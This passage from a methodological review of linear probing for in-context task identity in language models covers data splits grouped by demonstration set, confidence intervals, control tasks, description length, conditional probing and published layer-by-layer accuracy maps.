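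A low score doesn't rule out linear decodability either. If most of the distance between activations comes from the words in the prompt, the nearest neighbours will be prompts with similar words, but logistic regression may still find a direction that separates the tasks. The score suits studies of how activations cluster, such as Han and colleagues' comparison of models throughout pretraining, but studies that make claims about linear probes should include results from one.

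### Why training accuracy is worthless

A straight line can separate any three points in a plane that do not all lie on one line, however we divide them into two classes. With four points, this fails for two of the sixteen possible labellings. If the points are the corners of a square, these are the two labellings in which adjacent corners have different labels. More generally, an affine classifier, which computes a weighted sum plus a constant, can separate every two-way labelling of up to $d+1$ points in general position in $d$ dimensions.

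To see why, append a 1 to each activation to get $\tilde h_i = (h_i, 1)$, which has $d+1$ coordinates. General position means here that no point lies in the line, plane or higher-dimensional flat through the others, so the vectors $\tilde h_i$ are linearly independent. For any target numbers $y_i$, the equations

$$w\cdot\tilde h_i = y_i, \qquad i = 1,\dots,n, \quad n\le d+1,$$

then have a solution. Setting $y_i$ to $+1$ for one class and $-1$ for the other gives a classifier that makes no errors. One such $w$ for each task, with $+1$ for that task and $-1$ for the rest, fits any labelling with more than two classes as well.

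Li and colleagues held out 25% of their 1,400 activations, leaving 1,050 for training and 350 for testing. Activations have $d = 2{,}560$ dimensions even in the smallest of their three Gemma models, so a linear probe without regularisation could reach 100% training accuracy with shuffled task labels. More data helps only slowly, since a probe could still separate half of all two-way labellings of $2(d+1) = 5{,}122$ points. Only accuracy on the 350 held-out activations can show that a probe found something that holds for new prompts.

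Regularisation makes a probe less likely to fit arbitrary labels perfectly, but training accuracy remains unreliable. Nearest-centroid probes overfit too, because each training activation shifts its own class centroid towards itself. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) reports that the usual estimate of class separation, which scales the distance between class means by the spread of the data, also becomes far too large when the number of dimensions reaches the sample size. The paper recommends cross-fitting, which estimates the separation on different data from those used to fit the direction.

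Another option is to reduce the number of dimensions before training the probe. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, joined activations from three tokens into vectors of 10,752 numbers and kept 128 directions using principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variance. But those directions need not be the ones that distinguish the tasks. When Li and colleagues tested classifiers on activations from the colon before the answer, accuracy for a group of list operations was 74.5% with all dimensions and 34.8% with the top twenty components.

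### Splitting by demonstration set

Held-out accuracy at a demonstration token is meaningful only if the held-out prompts use sets of demonstrations that don't appear in the training prompts. Suppose each task has 50 sets of demonstrations, and each set is combined with ten queries. Because of the causal mask, the ten prompts that share a set have identical activations at each demonstration token. A random split puts copies of these activations in both the training and held-out data, so the probe can score highly by recognising them. The task decodability score would be inflated even more. If at least eleven prompts share their demonstrations, every activation has ten exact copies with the same label, which guarantees a score of 100%. At the final prompt token, where Han and colleagues measured, different queries give different activations.

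Duplicates caused this problem in *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026). The study trained a control probe to distinguish two models fine-tuned on random data. The control was supposed to be uninformative, but its AUC was close to 1.0. Identical vectors turned up on both sides of the split, and keeping all copies of a vector on the same side removed the leak.

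A random split can also push accuracy below chance. In *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, each example came in two nearly identical versions with opposite labels. When a random split separated the versions, the probe gave the held-out version its twin's label, and accuracy at layer 8 was 24.4%. Keeping the versions together raised it to 56%. In the list set, a random split would separate the three versions of a set of lists, which could likewise hide task information in the activations. Keeping them together also makes the chance-level check at position 4 exact. The probe must give all three versions the same label there and get exactly one right, so held-out accuracy should be 33.3% with any classifier, apart from rounding errors in the model.

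How much a random split matters varies a good deal between studies:

| Study | Items kept together | Random split | Grouped split |
|---|---|---|---|
| *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026), small neural network | questions about one person | AUC 0.904 | AUC 0.765 |
| *When the Wrong Key Wins*, another method on the same data | questions about one person | AUC 0.917 | AUC 0.908 |
| *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), five models | variants of one problem | within 0.003 of the grouped AUC | near-perfect |
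| Jia and Mu | continuations of one question | within 2 points of the grouped result | main result |

*When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* recommends grouped splits as the default and uses the gap between grouped and ungrouped results as an easily computed measure of leakage. For in-context tasks, splits should be grouped by demonstration set.

The same rule applies when a researcher pools several tokens from one prompt, such as all its newlines. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) first trained and tested probes on randomly chosen positions in the same long sequence. Because neighbouring positions had similar states, it then repeated the evaluation twice, first training and testing on separate blocks of the sequence and then testing on a different sequence.

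### Choosing the best layer and repeating the measurement

The highest accuracy in a map tends to overstate the true accuracy, because it usually comes from a cell that scored high partly by chance. Suppose the true accuracy is 80% at each of 28 layers and the researcher scores 24 held-out prompts per layer. If errors at different layers were independent, the best layer would score about 95% on average. Real errors at neighbouring layers are correlated, which reduces the overestimate but does not remove it.

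Researchers can solve this by using a third set of prompts, for validation, to pick the layer and then reporting that layer's accuracy on test prompts that played no part in the choice. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* applies the same principle when training each probe, selecting the version with the highest validation accuracy and reporting its test accuracy. Han and colleagues, in contrast, computed their score at every layer and chose the layer that best encoded the task. Li and colleagues avoided the problem in their main comparison of tokens by choosing the layer where task vectors worked best when patched into other prompts, which is a separate measurement.

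Repeating the experiment shows how much a result depends on the particular prompts. Changing only the classifier's random seed has little effect, because the regularised logistic loss has a single minimum and nearest centroids involve no randomness. The seed should change the split or, better, the prompts. Enouen and Galhotra drew 1,000 training prompts and 1,000 test prompts, fitted the probe, and repeated everything eight times with new prompts. In one model, a probe for the position of an item in a list of twenty scored 94.8% on average, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points. *Contextual Representation Flow Across Depth in State-Space and Transformer Architectures* (2025) averages over seeds before taking the maximum over layers, so that one lucky run can't determine the peak. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay* uses a single 80/20 split with a fixed seed.

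### How many held-out prompts are enough

Cheng and Zhang do not state how many prompts they scored at each layer, but every probe accuracy they report is a multiple of 1/24. This suggests that they used 24 held-out prompts, three for each of the eight tasks. They report confidence intervals for their interventions but not for their probe accuracies.

For a proportion $\hat p$ measured on $n$ independent prompts, the Wilson interval is

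$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\;\pm\; z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}},$$

with $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence. Assuming 24 prompts, it gives the following ranges:

| Correct | Accuracy | 95% interval | Where Cheng and Zhang report this accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 of 24 | 70.8% | 51–85% | First query token, layers 6 and 24 |
| 20 of 24 | 83.3% | 64–93% | First query token, layer 12 |
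| 24 of 24 | 100% | 86–100% | Last demonstration token and separator, layer 4 onwards |

The more familiar interval, $\hat p \pm z\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, has zero width at 100% accuracy, so 24 correct answers out of 24 would wrongly imply that the probe never fails. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends Wilson or Bayesian intervals for small samples, for this reason among others. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) compared methods and found that the Wilson interval was among the best for data with two outcomes. For a score of 88% on 30 cases, *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) reports a familiar interval of 76% to almost 100% and a Wilson interval of 72% to 96%.

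At 100% accuracy, the lower Wilson limit simplifies to $n/(n+z^2)$, so a probe would have to classify 381 prompts without an error for the limit to reach 99%. With Li and colleagues' 350 held-out activations, a perfect score over all tasks would give a lower limit of 98.9%, but a perfect score on a single task with 25 activations would give only 87%.

These intervals assume independent prompts. If prompts share demonstrations, their errors tend to coincide, and the true uncertainty is larger than the intervals indicate. For groups of $m$ prompts whose errors have correlation $\rho$, the effective sample size is about $n/(1+(m-1)\rho)$. With three prompts per group and $\rho = 0.5$, 24 prompts have an effective sample size of about 12.

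Cheng and Zhang say that accuracy at the first query token peaks at layer 12 and then declines slightly. It falls from 83.3% at layer 12 to 70.8% at layer 24, a difference of three prompts out of 24. The evidence for a decline would be strongest if the layer 24 probe failed on three prompts that the layer 12 probe classified correctly, and all other results were the same. Even then, if neither layer were better, the three changes would all go in the same direction with probability 1/4, the same as three coin tosses all landing the same way. The decline could therefore easily be chance.

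To tell accuracies $p_1$ and $p_2$ apart on separate sets of prompts, with a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, a researcher needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

prompts per layer. For 83% and 71% this gives $7.85 \times 0.347 / 0.0144 \approx 190$. Scoring the same prompts at both layers usually requires fewer, because prompts that both probes get right or both get wrong say nothing about the difference. If only the first probe is right on 16% of prompts and only the second on 4%, about 107 prompts are enough. This comparison requires the result for every prompt at every layer, so the researcher should save the individual predictions along with the accuracies.

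## Controls that separate task information from surface cues

A probe's high accuracy on held-out prompts can come from the task the model inferred or from a surface cue. Collecting more prompts of the same kind won't show which, so controls remove either the task or the cue and measure how much accuracy remains. Most of these controls come from research on properties of single words, such as part of speech, and must be adapted for whole prompts.

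### Baselines from the text alone

The simplest baselines train a classifier on the text alone, without the language model. One is a probe on the token's own embedding, but at a newline this is too easy to beat, because attention can bring in earlier words from the first layer onwards. A fairer baseline averages the embeddings of all tokens up to the newline, which preserves which words occurred but not their order. It would separate French translation from antonyms almost perfectly. On the three list tasks it should score at chance, because every demonstration repeats one word from its list, and the average is the same whether that word came first, in the middle or last.

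Published studies more often use word counts as the control. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing* (2026), probes for the cognitive level a prompt demands reached 90%, well ahead of simple text classifiers. *Structured but Silent* (2026) used a harder test, 220 requests whose wording pointed to the wrong answer. Probes on Llama 3.1 8B predicted three properties of these requests and beat a word-count classifier by 11.7 to 22.9 percentage points. In *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026), probes did not beat a classifier based on weighted word counts at every layer of all five models. Even when a probe clearly outperforms a text classifier, the result rules out only the cues that the classifier can represent, and word counts can't represent word order.

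### Untrained and differently trained models

An untrained model has the same architecture as the model under study but random weights. Its attention still mixes earlier tokens into later positions, so probing it shows how much accuracy the architecture and the probe can produce without anything learned from text. This accuracy is often high. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, point out that probe accuracy is not substantially higher for pretrained representations than for random ones. A stricter version of this baseline keeps the trained embeddings and randomises only the layers, so that both models start from the same word vectors. If the trained model still does better, its layers have learned something relevant to the labels, but they may have learned to detect French words better rather than to infer the task.

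Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What Learning Algorithm Is In-Context Learning?*, trained transformers on sequences of pairs $(x, y)$ with $y = w \cdot x$, drawing a new weight vector $w$ for each sequence so that the model had to infer $w$ from the pairs. They then probed for two quantities that a regression algorithm would compute on the way to its prediction. Probes could predict $X^\top Y$ from around layer 7 and the least-squares estimate of $w$ from around layer 12. As a control, they trained a model on sequences where every entry of $w$ was always 1, so it never needed to infer anything from earlier pairs. When they fed this model sequences with varying weights, probes on its activations had much higher errors.

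The control shows that these quantities are not easy to decode from every transformer that has processed the same numbers, but it doesn't fully show that the first model computes them. The control model can predict each $y$ by adding up the entries of the current $x$, so it may discard the earlier values of $y$, in which case no probe could recover the weights. For the list tasks, the equivalent control would be a small transformer trained only on first-item prompts and probed on all three tasks.

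Training a model for each control is rarely practical with large language models, but researchers can sometimes use matched models that already exist. Enouen and Galhotra probed three 665-million-parameter models that had the same training settings but different attention designs. Linear probes recovered positions less well from the design that supplies position information only to its local attention layers. This difference is unlikely to have come from the probe or the data, because the models' training was matched.

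### Mismatched pairs

Another control keeps the words of each prompt and breaks the link between inputs and outputs. Moving each output of the antonym prompt to the next pair up gives this:

```
hot → small
big → slow
fast → cold
tall →
```

Shifting all the outputs by one place is better than reordering them randomly, which would leave one pair intact on average, whatever the number of demonstrations. The researcher then trains and tests a new probe on mismatched prompts from every task. Its accuracy shows how well vocabulary and output format identify the task without correct pairs. Running the original probe on the same prompts tests whether that probe relied on the pairing. If it still classifies the prompt above as antonyms, it did not need correct pairs.

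On Cheng and Zhang's eight tasks, a new probe would almost certainly score well at the last output token, because "CAT" is in capitals whether or not it follows "cat". Sentiment has the further problem that about half the pairs remain correct after the shift, because there are only two labels and they are equally common.

In the list set, moving outputs within a prompt doesn't remove the task. If "lamp river coat" is now paired with "stone" and "stone bread cloud" with "lamp", both outputs are still the first words of lists in the same prompt, and a model could detect this. Outputs should instead come from other prompts for the same task. This keeps each task's distribution of output words but removes every relation between the outputs and the lists, so accuracy should fall to 33.3%.

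A probe with high accuracy on mismatched prompts may still be detecting task information, because a model may infer translation from English inputs and French outputs even if every pair is wrong. If the model still translates the query correctly, that would be evidence that it inferred the task, though from the vocabulary rather than the pairs.

### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, changed the labels instead of the text. They studied probes for parts of speech on ELMo, a language model from 2018. Their control task gives each word in the vocabulary a random tag, which the word keeps in every sentence. Only memorising words can solve this task, so its accuracy indicates how much of the original result memorisation could explain. They define selectivity as the difference:

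$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

*Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) builds the control in two steps that also work for prompts. Suppose a study has two tasks, giving an adjective's antonym and giving its synonym. The researcher first randomly labels every adjective "antonym" or "synonym", then gives each prompt the label of its last output word. If "slow" is labelled "synonym", every prompt ending in "slow" counts as a synonym prompt, even if its pairs are antonyms. The control probe has the same form and settings as the real one.

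Suppose the real probe scores 94% at layer 2 and 95% at layer 14, and the control probe scores 88% and 61%. Selectivity is then 6 points at layer 2 and 34 at layer 14, even though the real probe's accuracy is nearly the same at both. At layer 2, a probe that had only memorised which adjectives tend to appear in which task might have done nearly as well. Hewitt and Liang found a smaller difference in ELMo, where a linear probe scored 97.2% on the first layer and 96.6% on the second, with selectivity of 26.0 and 31.4. They suggest that word identity is easier to access in the first layer.

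The control works only if training and held-out prompts share words. If 90% of held-out prompts end in a word from the training set, a control probe's expected accuracy is at most $0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.5 = 95\%$. With completely separate word pools, the maximum would be 50%, and any probe that did well on the real task would have high selectivity. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes a control task more loosely, as one that assigns random labels to inputs. This version has the same weakness if every prompt gets its own random label, because no probe can then beat chance on held-out prompts unless the split leaks. It is useful for finding duplicates across the split, but it doesn't measure how much the probe can memorise from words.

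High selectivity also doesn't rule out surface cues that follow a pattern. A probe can learn from a few examples that capital letters indicate the uppercase task, but it has to learn random labels word by word. Its selectivity would therefore be high even if it detected only the form of the output.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether an activation from a model's written reasoning will succeed when patched into another run. Activations from early positions succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position. The paper therefore trains control probes on labels shuffled only among activations at the same position, which preserves the relationship between position and success but removes any other. All 50 probes beat the control, by an average of 0.28 AUC for one model and 0.26 for the other.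 A similar control for task identity would shuffle task labels only among prompts of equal length, so the control probe could learn only how length relates to the task.

Other researchers have criticised the assumptions behind control tasks. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* argues that control tasks are unlike any linguistic task because they are best solved by memorisation. For example, "love" gets the same label whether it is a noun or a verb. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reported 74.5% accuracy on a control task, although other evidence suggested that its method was highly selective. The paper questions the assumption that random labels cannot be present in the representation. Each random label depends only on the word, so any activation that identifies the word also gives a probe enough information to predict the label. Control accuracy therefore depends on the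 activations as well as the probe.

### Description length

Voita and Titov measure how much effort a probe needs to reach its accuracy. Imagine sending the task labels to someone who already has the activations. A probe that predicts the labels well shortens the message, because a label with predicted probability $p$ costs $-\log_2 p$ bits. To account for the cost of learning the probe, their online code sends the labels in blocks. The first $t_1$ labels cost $\log_2 K$ bits each for $K$ tasks. A probe $p_i$ trained on the first $t_i$ labels then encodes the next block:

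$$L = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1}\;\sum_{j=t_i+1}^{t_{i+1}} \log_2 p_i(T_j \mid h_j).$$

The sum measures how quickly the probe learns. For the list tasks with a Null class there are four labels, so each label in the first block costs 2 bits. Two layers with the same final accuracy might give the following costs:

| Prompts | Bits per label, layer 4 | Bits per label, layer 14 |
|---|---|---|
| 1–25 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
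| 26–50 | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| 51–100 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| 101–200 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 201–400 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Total for 400 labels | 265 bits | 140 bits |

By the last block both probes predict equally well, but the probe at layer 14 needed far fewer prompts to learn. This difference is useful for comparing cells in an accuracy map when many have reached the ceiling. Voita and Titov's probes scored 97.5% and 97.3% for parts of speech on ELMo's first two layers above the embeddings, yet the second layer's code was a fifth longer. At the embedding layer, the probe was more accurate on random control labels (96.3%) than on real ones (93.7%), which would make selectivity negative. But the code for the real labels was much shorter, at 173 kilobits compared with 302.

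Their second method, the variational code, explicitly includes the bits needed to encode the probe's weights. It gave similar results but requires a different kind of probe, while the online code only requires training an ordinary probe repeatedly. In the online code, prompts that share demonstrations should go in the same block, for the same reason they belong on the same side of a split. Overconfident probes can also inflate the total codelength, since a single example adds about 10 bits if the probe gives the correct label a probability of 0.001.

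A short description length shows that the label is easy to extract from the activations, but so is a label that a surface cue reveals. If capital letters revealed the label, for example, the description length would be very short. Description length measures accessibility better than accuracy does, but it still has to be used with controls that remove the cue.

### Simple probes or accurate ones

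Hewitt and Liang's results are a standard argument for simple probes. A linear probe and a network with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored almost the same on parts of speech, 97.2% and 97.3%, but on the control task they scored 71.2% and 92.8%. The hidden layer barely improved accuracy on the real task but made the probe much better at memorising. Dropout, a common form of regularisation, did not reliably increase selectivity, the gap between real-task and control-task accuracy. Cutting the hidden layer to ten units raised selectivity from 4.5 to 16.6 points with almost no loss of accuracy on parts of speech.

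*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* argues for the most accurate probe available. The reasoning follows from a bound that holds for any probe $q$:

$$I(T; h) \;\ge\; H(T) - \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 q(T \mid h)\big].$$

Here $H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the task before looking at the activation, and the last term is the probe's expected cross-entropy loss per label on new prompts. Four equally likely tasks have $H(T) = 2$ bits, so a linear probe with a loss of 0.9 bits shows that the activation contains at least 1.1 bits about the task. If a larger probe network has a loss of 0.3 bits, the activation must contain at least 1.7 bits. On this view, choosing the weaker probe only loosens the lower bound.

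Linear probes and more powerful probes support different claims about where a model stores task information. Suppose that attention has copied the list and the output word to a newline by layer 2, but the model hasn't compared them yet. A powerful probe can do the comparison itself and score 100%. That score correctly shows that the activation determines the task, but the model may not make the task explicit until much later. A linear probe is much less able to do the comparison, so it is better for finding where the model represents the task in a form that later layers can read easily. However, a researcher who wants to claim that a position contains no task information needs the most accurate probe, because a linear probe can miss some. Akyürek and colleagues found that a network with a hidden layer recovered both regression quantities better than a linear probe did, so linear probes alone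 would have understated what their models encoded.

### Conditioning on known cues

Some cues are part of the tasks and impossible to remove. Conditional probing, which Hewitt and colleagues proposed in 2021, measures what the activation adds to such a cue. The researcher trains one probe on the cue $b$ alone and another on the cue joined to the activation, and compares their costs per label on held-out prompts:

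$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 q_1(T \mid b)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 q_2(T \mid b, h)\big].$$

In Li and colleagues' nine list operations, input and output length are such a cue. Nine equally frequent operations have an uncertainty of $\log_2 9 = 3.17$ bits. The lengths divide them into groups of three, two, two, one and one. Once the lengths are known, the remaining uncertainty is

$$\tfrac{3}{9}\log_2 3 + \tfrac{2}{9}\log_2 2 + \tfrac{2}{9}\log_2 2 = 0.97 \text{ bits}.$$

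Lengths thus account for up to 2.20 of the 3.17 bits, and the activation can add at most 0.97. If every task had its own combination of lengths, the activation couldn't add any information, even if the model had inferred every task. Conditioning on a cue therefore can't show whether the model inferred the task when the cue always identifies it. It also controls only for the cues the researcher has thought of.

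A related method uses regression to remove the cue from the activations, then probes what is left. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* recommends this as a standard control but warns that it may also remove real differences in reasoning. When the regression included each prompt's source dataset, it could explain nearly all the variance in the activations. The paper suggests removing only the number of answer options and response length. Conditional probing avoids the risk of removing too much because it leaves the activations unchanged.

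### Training on one vocabulary and testing on another

The most demanding of these checks is to train a probe on prompts with one set of surface features and test it, without refitting, on prompts with another. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous Functional Differentiation in Large Language Models*, applied it to six rules about repeated words, using two vocabularies with no words in common. The rule ABBA, for example, becomes "cat dog dog cat" in one vocabulary and "oil pig pig oil" in the other. Each prompt contains two complete examples of a rule and the first three words of a third. They trained a logistic regression on the 120 prompts from one vocabulary (20 per rule), tested it on the other, and averaged the results for both directions. They used each layer's update, $h_{\ell} - h_{\ell-1}$, instead of its activations, to isolate what the layer adds.

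Probe accuracy in Qwen3-8B was higher in the middle layers than in the outer ones, and four other models showed a similar pattern. Zhang and colleagues give the accuracies only as curves, which should be compared with a higher baseline than the 16.7% expected from guessing. The six rules are AABA, AABB, ABAA, ABAB, ABBA and ABBB. Their first three letters form only three patterns, each shared by two rules, so a probe that detected only the pattern of the unfinished example could score 50%. It would do equally well on new words, without using either complete example. Only accuracy above 50% shows that information from the complete examples reached the end of the prompt.

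As a control, they trained a second probe to name the last visible word of the prompt. Its accuracy did not rise in the middle layers as the rule probe's did, and they take this as evidence that these layers work with rules rather than words. But this probe also used layer updates, and a layer that writes nothing new about a word leaves whatever earlier layers wrote about it in the residual stream.

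Linear probes can still recover word identity from full activations in deep layers. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, trained linear probes at every layer to identify the input token at each position. Accuracy was high in early layers, lowest around the middle, and partly recovered before falling again near the end. They also tested whether a sentence's activation was closer to that of a paraphrase or to that of a sentence with similar words but a different meaning. It was closer to the similarly worded sentence most often in the middle layers, where word identity was hardest to decode. A low score from a word probe is therefore weak evidence that wording no longer affects the activations, and probing a deeper layer doesn't prevent a task probe from relying on vocabulary.

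Probes can also transfer across many kinds of material. In *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026), probes for grammatical sentences worked on grammatical phenomena absent from their training data. Leaving out all tests on the training phenomenon lowered the share of successful probes by only about 4% in the critical region of the sentence and 2% in the final region.

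### When a probe fails to transfer

A probe that fails to transfer may have relied on a surface cue. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), one probe was trained on a single version of a rule and could succeed by detecting which of two slots in the prompt was larger. When the rule was reversed, the probe's AUC fell to 0.000 at layers 16 and 20, meaning that it ranked every positive example below every negative one. A score this far below chance shows that the probe was still detecting something reliably, but the relation between that signal and the label had flipped. Another probe, which identified the instruction in the prompt, had an AUC of at least 0.974 at layers 24 and 32 on every wording it had not seen.

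A probe can also fail on a new format because the model represents the task differently there. Suppose a probe for the list tasks works on prompts with arrows but fails on prompts that use "Input:" and "Output:". The model may have inferred the first-item task from both formats but stored it along a different direction for each. This would fit Cheng and Zhang's conclusion that their model encodes output templates. Since the list set has few leaks, high accuracy from a new probe trained on the second format would support this explanation over a surface cue.

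Sometimes a probe fails on another format only because that format shifts all the activations by a constant. For example, if activations for two tasks lie at 1 and 3 on a line in the arrow format, the probe puts its boundary at 2. If the other format adds 3 to everything, the tasks lie at 4 and 6, both on the same side of the boundary, and accuracy is 50%. Subtracting each format's mean puts the tasks at −1 and 1 in both formats, so a probe trained on the centered arrow-format activations also classifies the other format perfectly. Each format must have equal numbers of prompts per task, because otherwise its mean depends on the mix of tasks. Similar offsets can affect probes trained at one token position and tested at another.

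If centring doesn't help, the researcher can train one probe on both formats together and test it on a third, such as "Q:" and "A:". Success would indicate that all three formats share a direction that training on arrows alone had missed. If the probe fails on the third format but new probes trained and tested within each format succeed, the model probably encodes the task differently in each format. The task would still be linearly decodable at that layer and position, but it would be wrong to claim that the model represents it independently of format.

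## What published accuracy maps show

Cheng and Zhang report their probe accuracies as numbers, so their map is the easiest to check, but their tasks have heavy leakage. Other studies found curves with quite different shapes, but they also used different tasks, token positions and measures, and two of them predicted a different variable.

### Three positions in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct

The website of ICLR, a machine learning conference, lists Cheng and Zhang's paper, which is dated May 2026. The table gives the accuracy (%) of their nearest-centroid probe for eight tasks and five demonstrations, where guessing scores 12.5%. | Layer | Last demonstration token | Separator (presumably a newline) | First query token |
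|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75.0 | 62.5 | 12.5 |
| 2 | 87.5 | 75.0 | 25.0 |
| 4 | 100 | 100 | 62.5 |
| 8 | 100 | 100 | 75.0 |
| 12 | 100 | 100 | 83.3 |
| 16 | 100 | 100 | 75.0 |
| 20 | 100 | 100 | 75.0 |
| 24 | 100 | 100 | 70.8 |

Cheng and Zhang describe accuracy at the demonstration positions as near-perfect across all layers, but the accuracies they report are near-perfect only from layer 4 onward. They report no result for layer 3, so the probe may already reach 100% there. At the first query token, accuracy rises more slowly and never reaches 100%.

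The correct reading of the last column depends on the size of the test set. The earlier inference of 24 prompts is fairly safe. With 48 prompts, half of the possible scores would be odd multiples of 1/48, but none of the fifteen scores below 100% that Cheng and Zhang report is one.

Of 24 prompts, the probe at the first query token was right on 20, 19, 18, 18 and 17 at layers 12, 14, 16, 20 and 24. This three-prompt decline could easily be chance, as calculated earlier. The peak's location is just as uncertain, because layers 10 and 14 are each only one prompt below layer 12. At layers 0 and 2, the probe at the separator was right on three fewer prompts than the probe at the last demonstration token, which is also weak evidence of a real difference. The rise at the first query token from 3 correct answers at layer 0 to 15 at layer 4 is far too large to be chance.

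A probe can reach 100% accuracy even when the activations for different tasks point in fairly similar directions. Cheng and Zhang averaged the activations of 50 prompts per task at layer 12 and the last demonstration token. For uppercase, length, sentiment and pattern completion, the cosine similarities between these averages ranged from 0.65 to 0.75, or angles of about 41 to 49 degrees. Part of this similarity may come from a component that all activations at the layer share, which cancels when the probe compares distances. Cheng and Zhang report that the averages cluster into procedural, numeric and semantic tasks, but the most similar pair among these four is length and pattern completion, which they assign to different groups.

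### Format tokens in Gemma 3 and Qwen3

Li and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, mapped linear-probe accuracy across whole prompts in Gemma 3 (4B, 12B and 27B) and Qwen3 (4B, 8B and 14B). The probes for fourteen tasks were almost perfectly accurate at all five format tokens, from the "Q" to the colon before the answer. Li and colleagues report that task identity becomes decodable once the model has processed one full example and stays decodable for the rest of the prompt.

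A probe could do fairly well even before the first output. The fourteen tasks use six kinds of input:

| Kind of input | Number of tasks |
|---|---|
| Country | 1 |
| Product | 1 |
| Single English word | 3 |
| Three-word list with colours | 3 |
| Three-word list with fruits | 3 |
| Five-word list | 3 |

A classifier that recognised only the kind of input would score $6/14$, or 43%, so a probe at the newline in the first example could reach up to that accuracy from the question alone. In the nine list operations with shared vocabulary, where accuracy also stayed high, the input has either three or five words, so such a classifier would score $2/9$, or 22%.

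An accuracy map with a separate probe in each cell can't show whether the model represents the task the same way at different tokens. Li and colleagues tested this at layer 29 of Gemma 3 27B, using eight demonstrations and a larger set of tasks, some with longer answers. They trained one classifier on four format tokens and tested it in new prompts on the fifth, the colon before the answer, where chance accuracy was about 3%.

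| Training tokens | List operations | Other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| "Q", its colon, newline, "A" | 74.5% | 100% |
| "Q", newline, "A" | 80.7% | 100% |

The classifier transferred well, so all these tokens share at least some of the directions that identify tasks. However, transfer was perfect for tasks such as naming capitals and translating into French, which vocabulary alone could identify, and weaker for the list operations, where vocabulary helps least. Some of the shared directions may therefore represent the words in the prompt rather than an inferred rule.

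### Differences between tasks at the final prompt token

Han and colleagues measured only the final prompt token, using the nearest-neighbour score and the two families of similar tasks described earlier. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, the average score with four demonstrations peaked at layer 15 for parts of speech (0.68) and at layer 13 for binary operations (0.43). Guessing would score 0.14.

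These averages hide large differences between tasks. With ten demonstrations, the activations for nouns, pronouns, AND and OR formed distinct clusters, but other tasks still overlapped with the Null class. Extra demonstrations also raised the score much more for some tasks than others. A single curve for the whole family of tasks would suggest that the model gradually identifies every task, when it may identify some well and others hardly at all.

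A plausible explanation for the low scores is that the model often failed to infer the task, in which case its activations couldn't be expected to identify the task reliably. With four demonstrations, Llama-3.1-8B gave the exact answer on only 25.5% of the part-of-speech prompts and 26.2% of the binary prompts, whereas Cheng and Zhang's model scored between 96% and 100% on each of its tasks. Han and colleagues found that tasks with higher decodability also tended to have higher answer accuracy, and this held in Llama-3.1-70B and three sizes of Gemma 2.

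Fine-tuning shows that the tasks themselves did not prevent a high score:

| Llama-3.1-8B | Decodability, parts of speech | Answer accuracy | Decodability, binary operations | Answer accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.68 | 25.5% | 0.43 | 26.2% |
| First ten layers fine-tuned | 0.95 | 69.4% | 0.85 | 90.2% |
| Last ten layers fine-tuned | 0.68 | 33.9% | 0.43 | 66.3% |

Han and colleagues point out that fine-tuning the last ten layers leaves decodability unchanged. The architecture guarantees this, because layers 23 to 32 cannot affect an activation at layer 13 or 15. The 40-point rise in answer accuracy on the binary operations is more informative, because it shows that the model can get much better at a task without any change in how decodable the task is at the layer where decodability peaked.

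Han and colleagues also trained a small twelve-layer transformer on regression problems. They divided sixteen input numbers into four non-overlapping groups of four, and each task used one group. Each output was a weighted sum of the inputs in that group, plus a little noise. The group can't be inferred from an output alone, because outputs have the same distribution for all four groups. At the output token of the twentieth demonstration, the activations separated clearly by group only from layer 5 onwards. Han and colleagues judged this mainly from UMAP plots, which draw high-dimensional points in two dimensions and can distort the distances between them.

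### Variance within tasks and distance between them

Probe accuracy counts correct classifications but doesn't show how compact or how far apart the tasks are. Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *From Compression to Expansion*, measured this directly at the final prompt token. For $N$ activations of task $t$ at one layer, with average $\bar h_t$, the within-task variance is

$$\mathrm{var}_t = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert h_{i,t}-\bar h_t\rVert^2.$$

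They compare this variance with the squared distances between task averages to get the task-distance normalised variance:

$$\mathrm{TDNV} = \sum_{t}\sum_{t'\neq t}\frac{\mathrm{var}_t+\mathrm{var}_{t'}}{2\,\lVert\bar h_t-\bar h_{t'}\rVert^2}.$$

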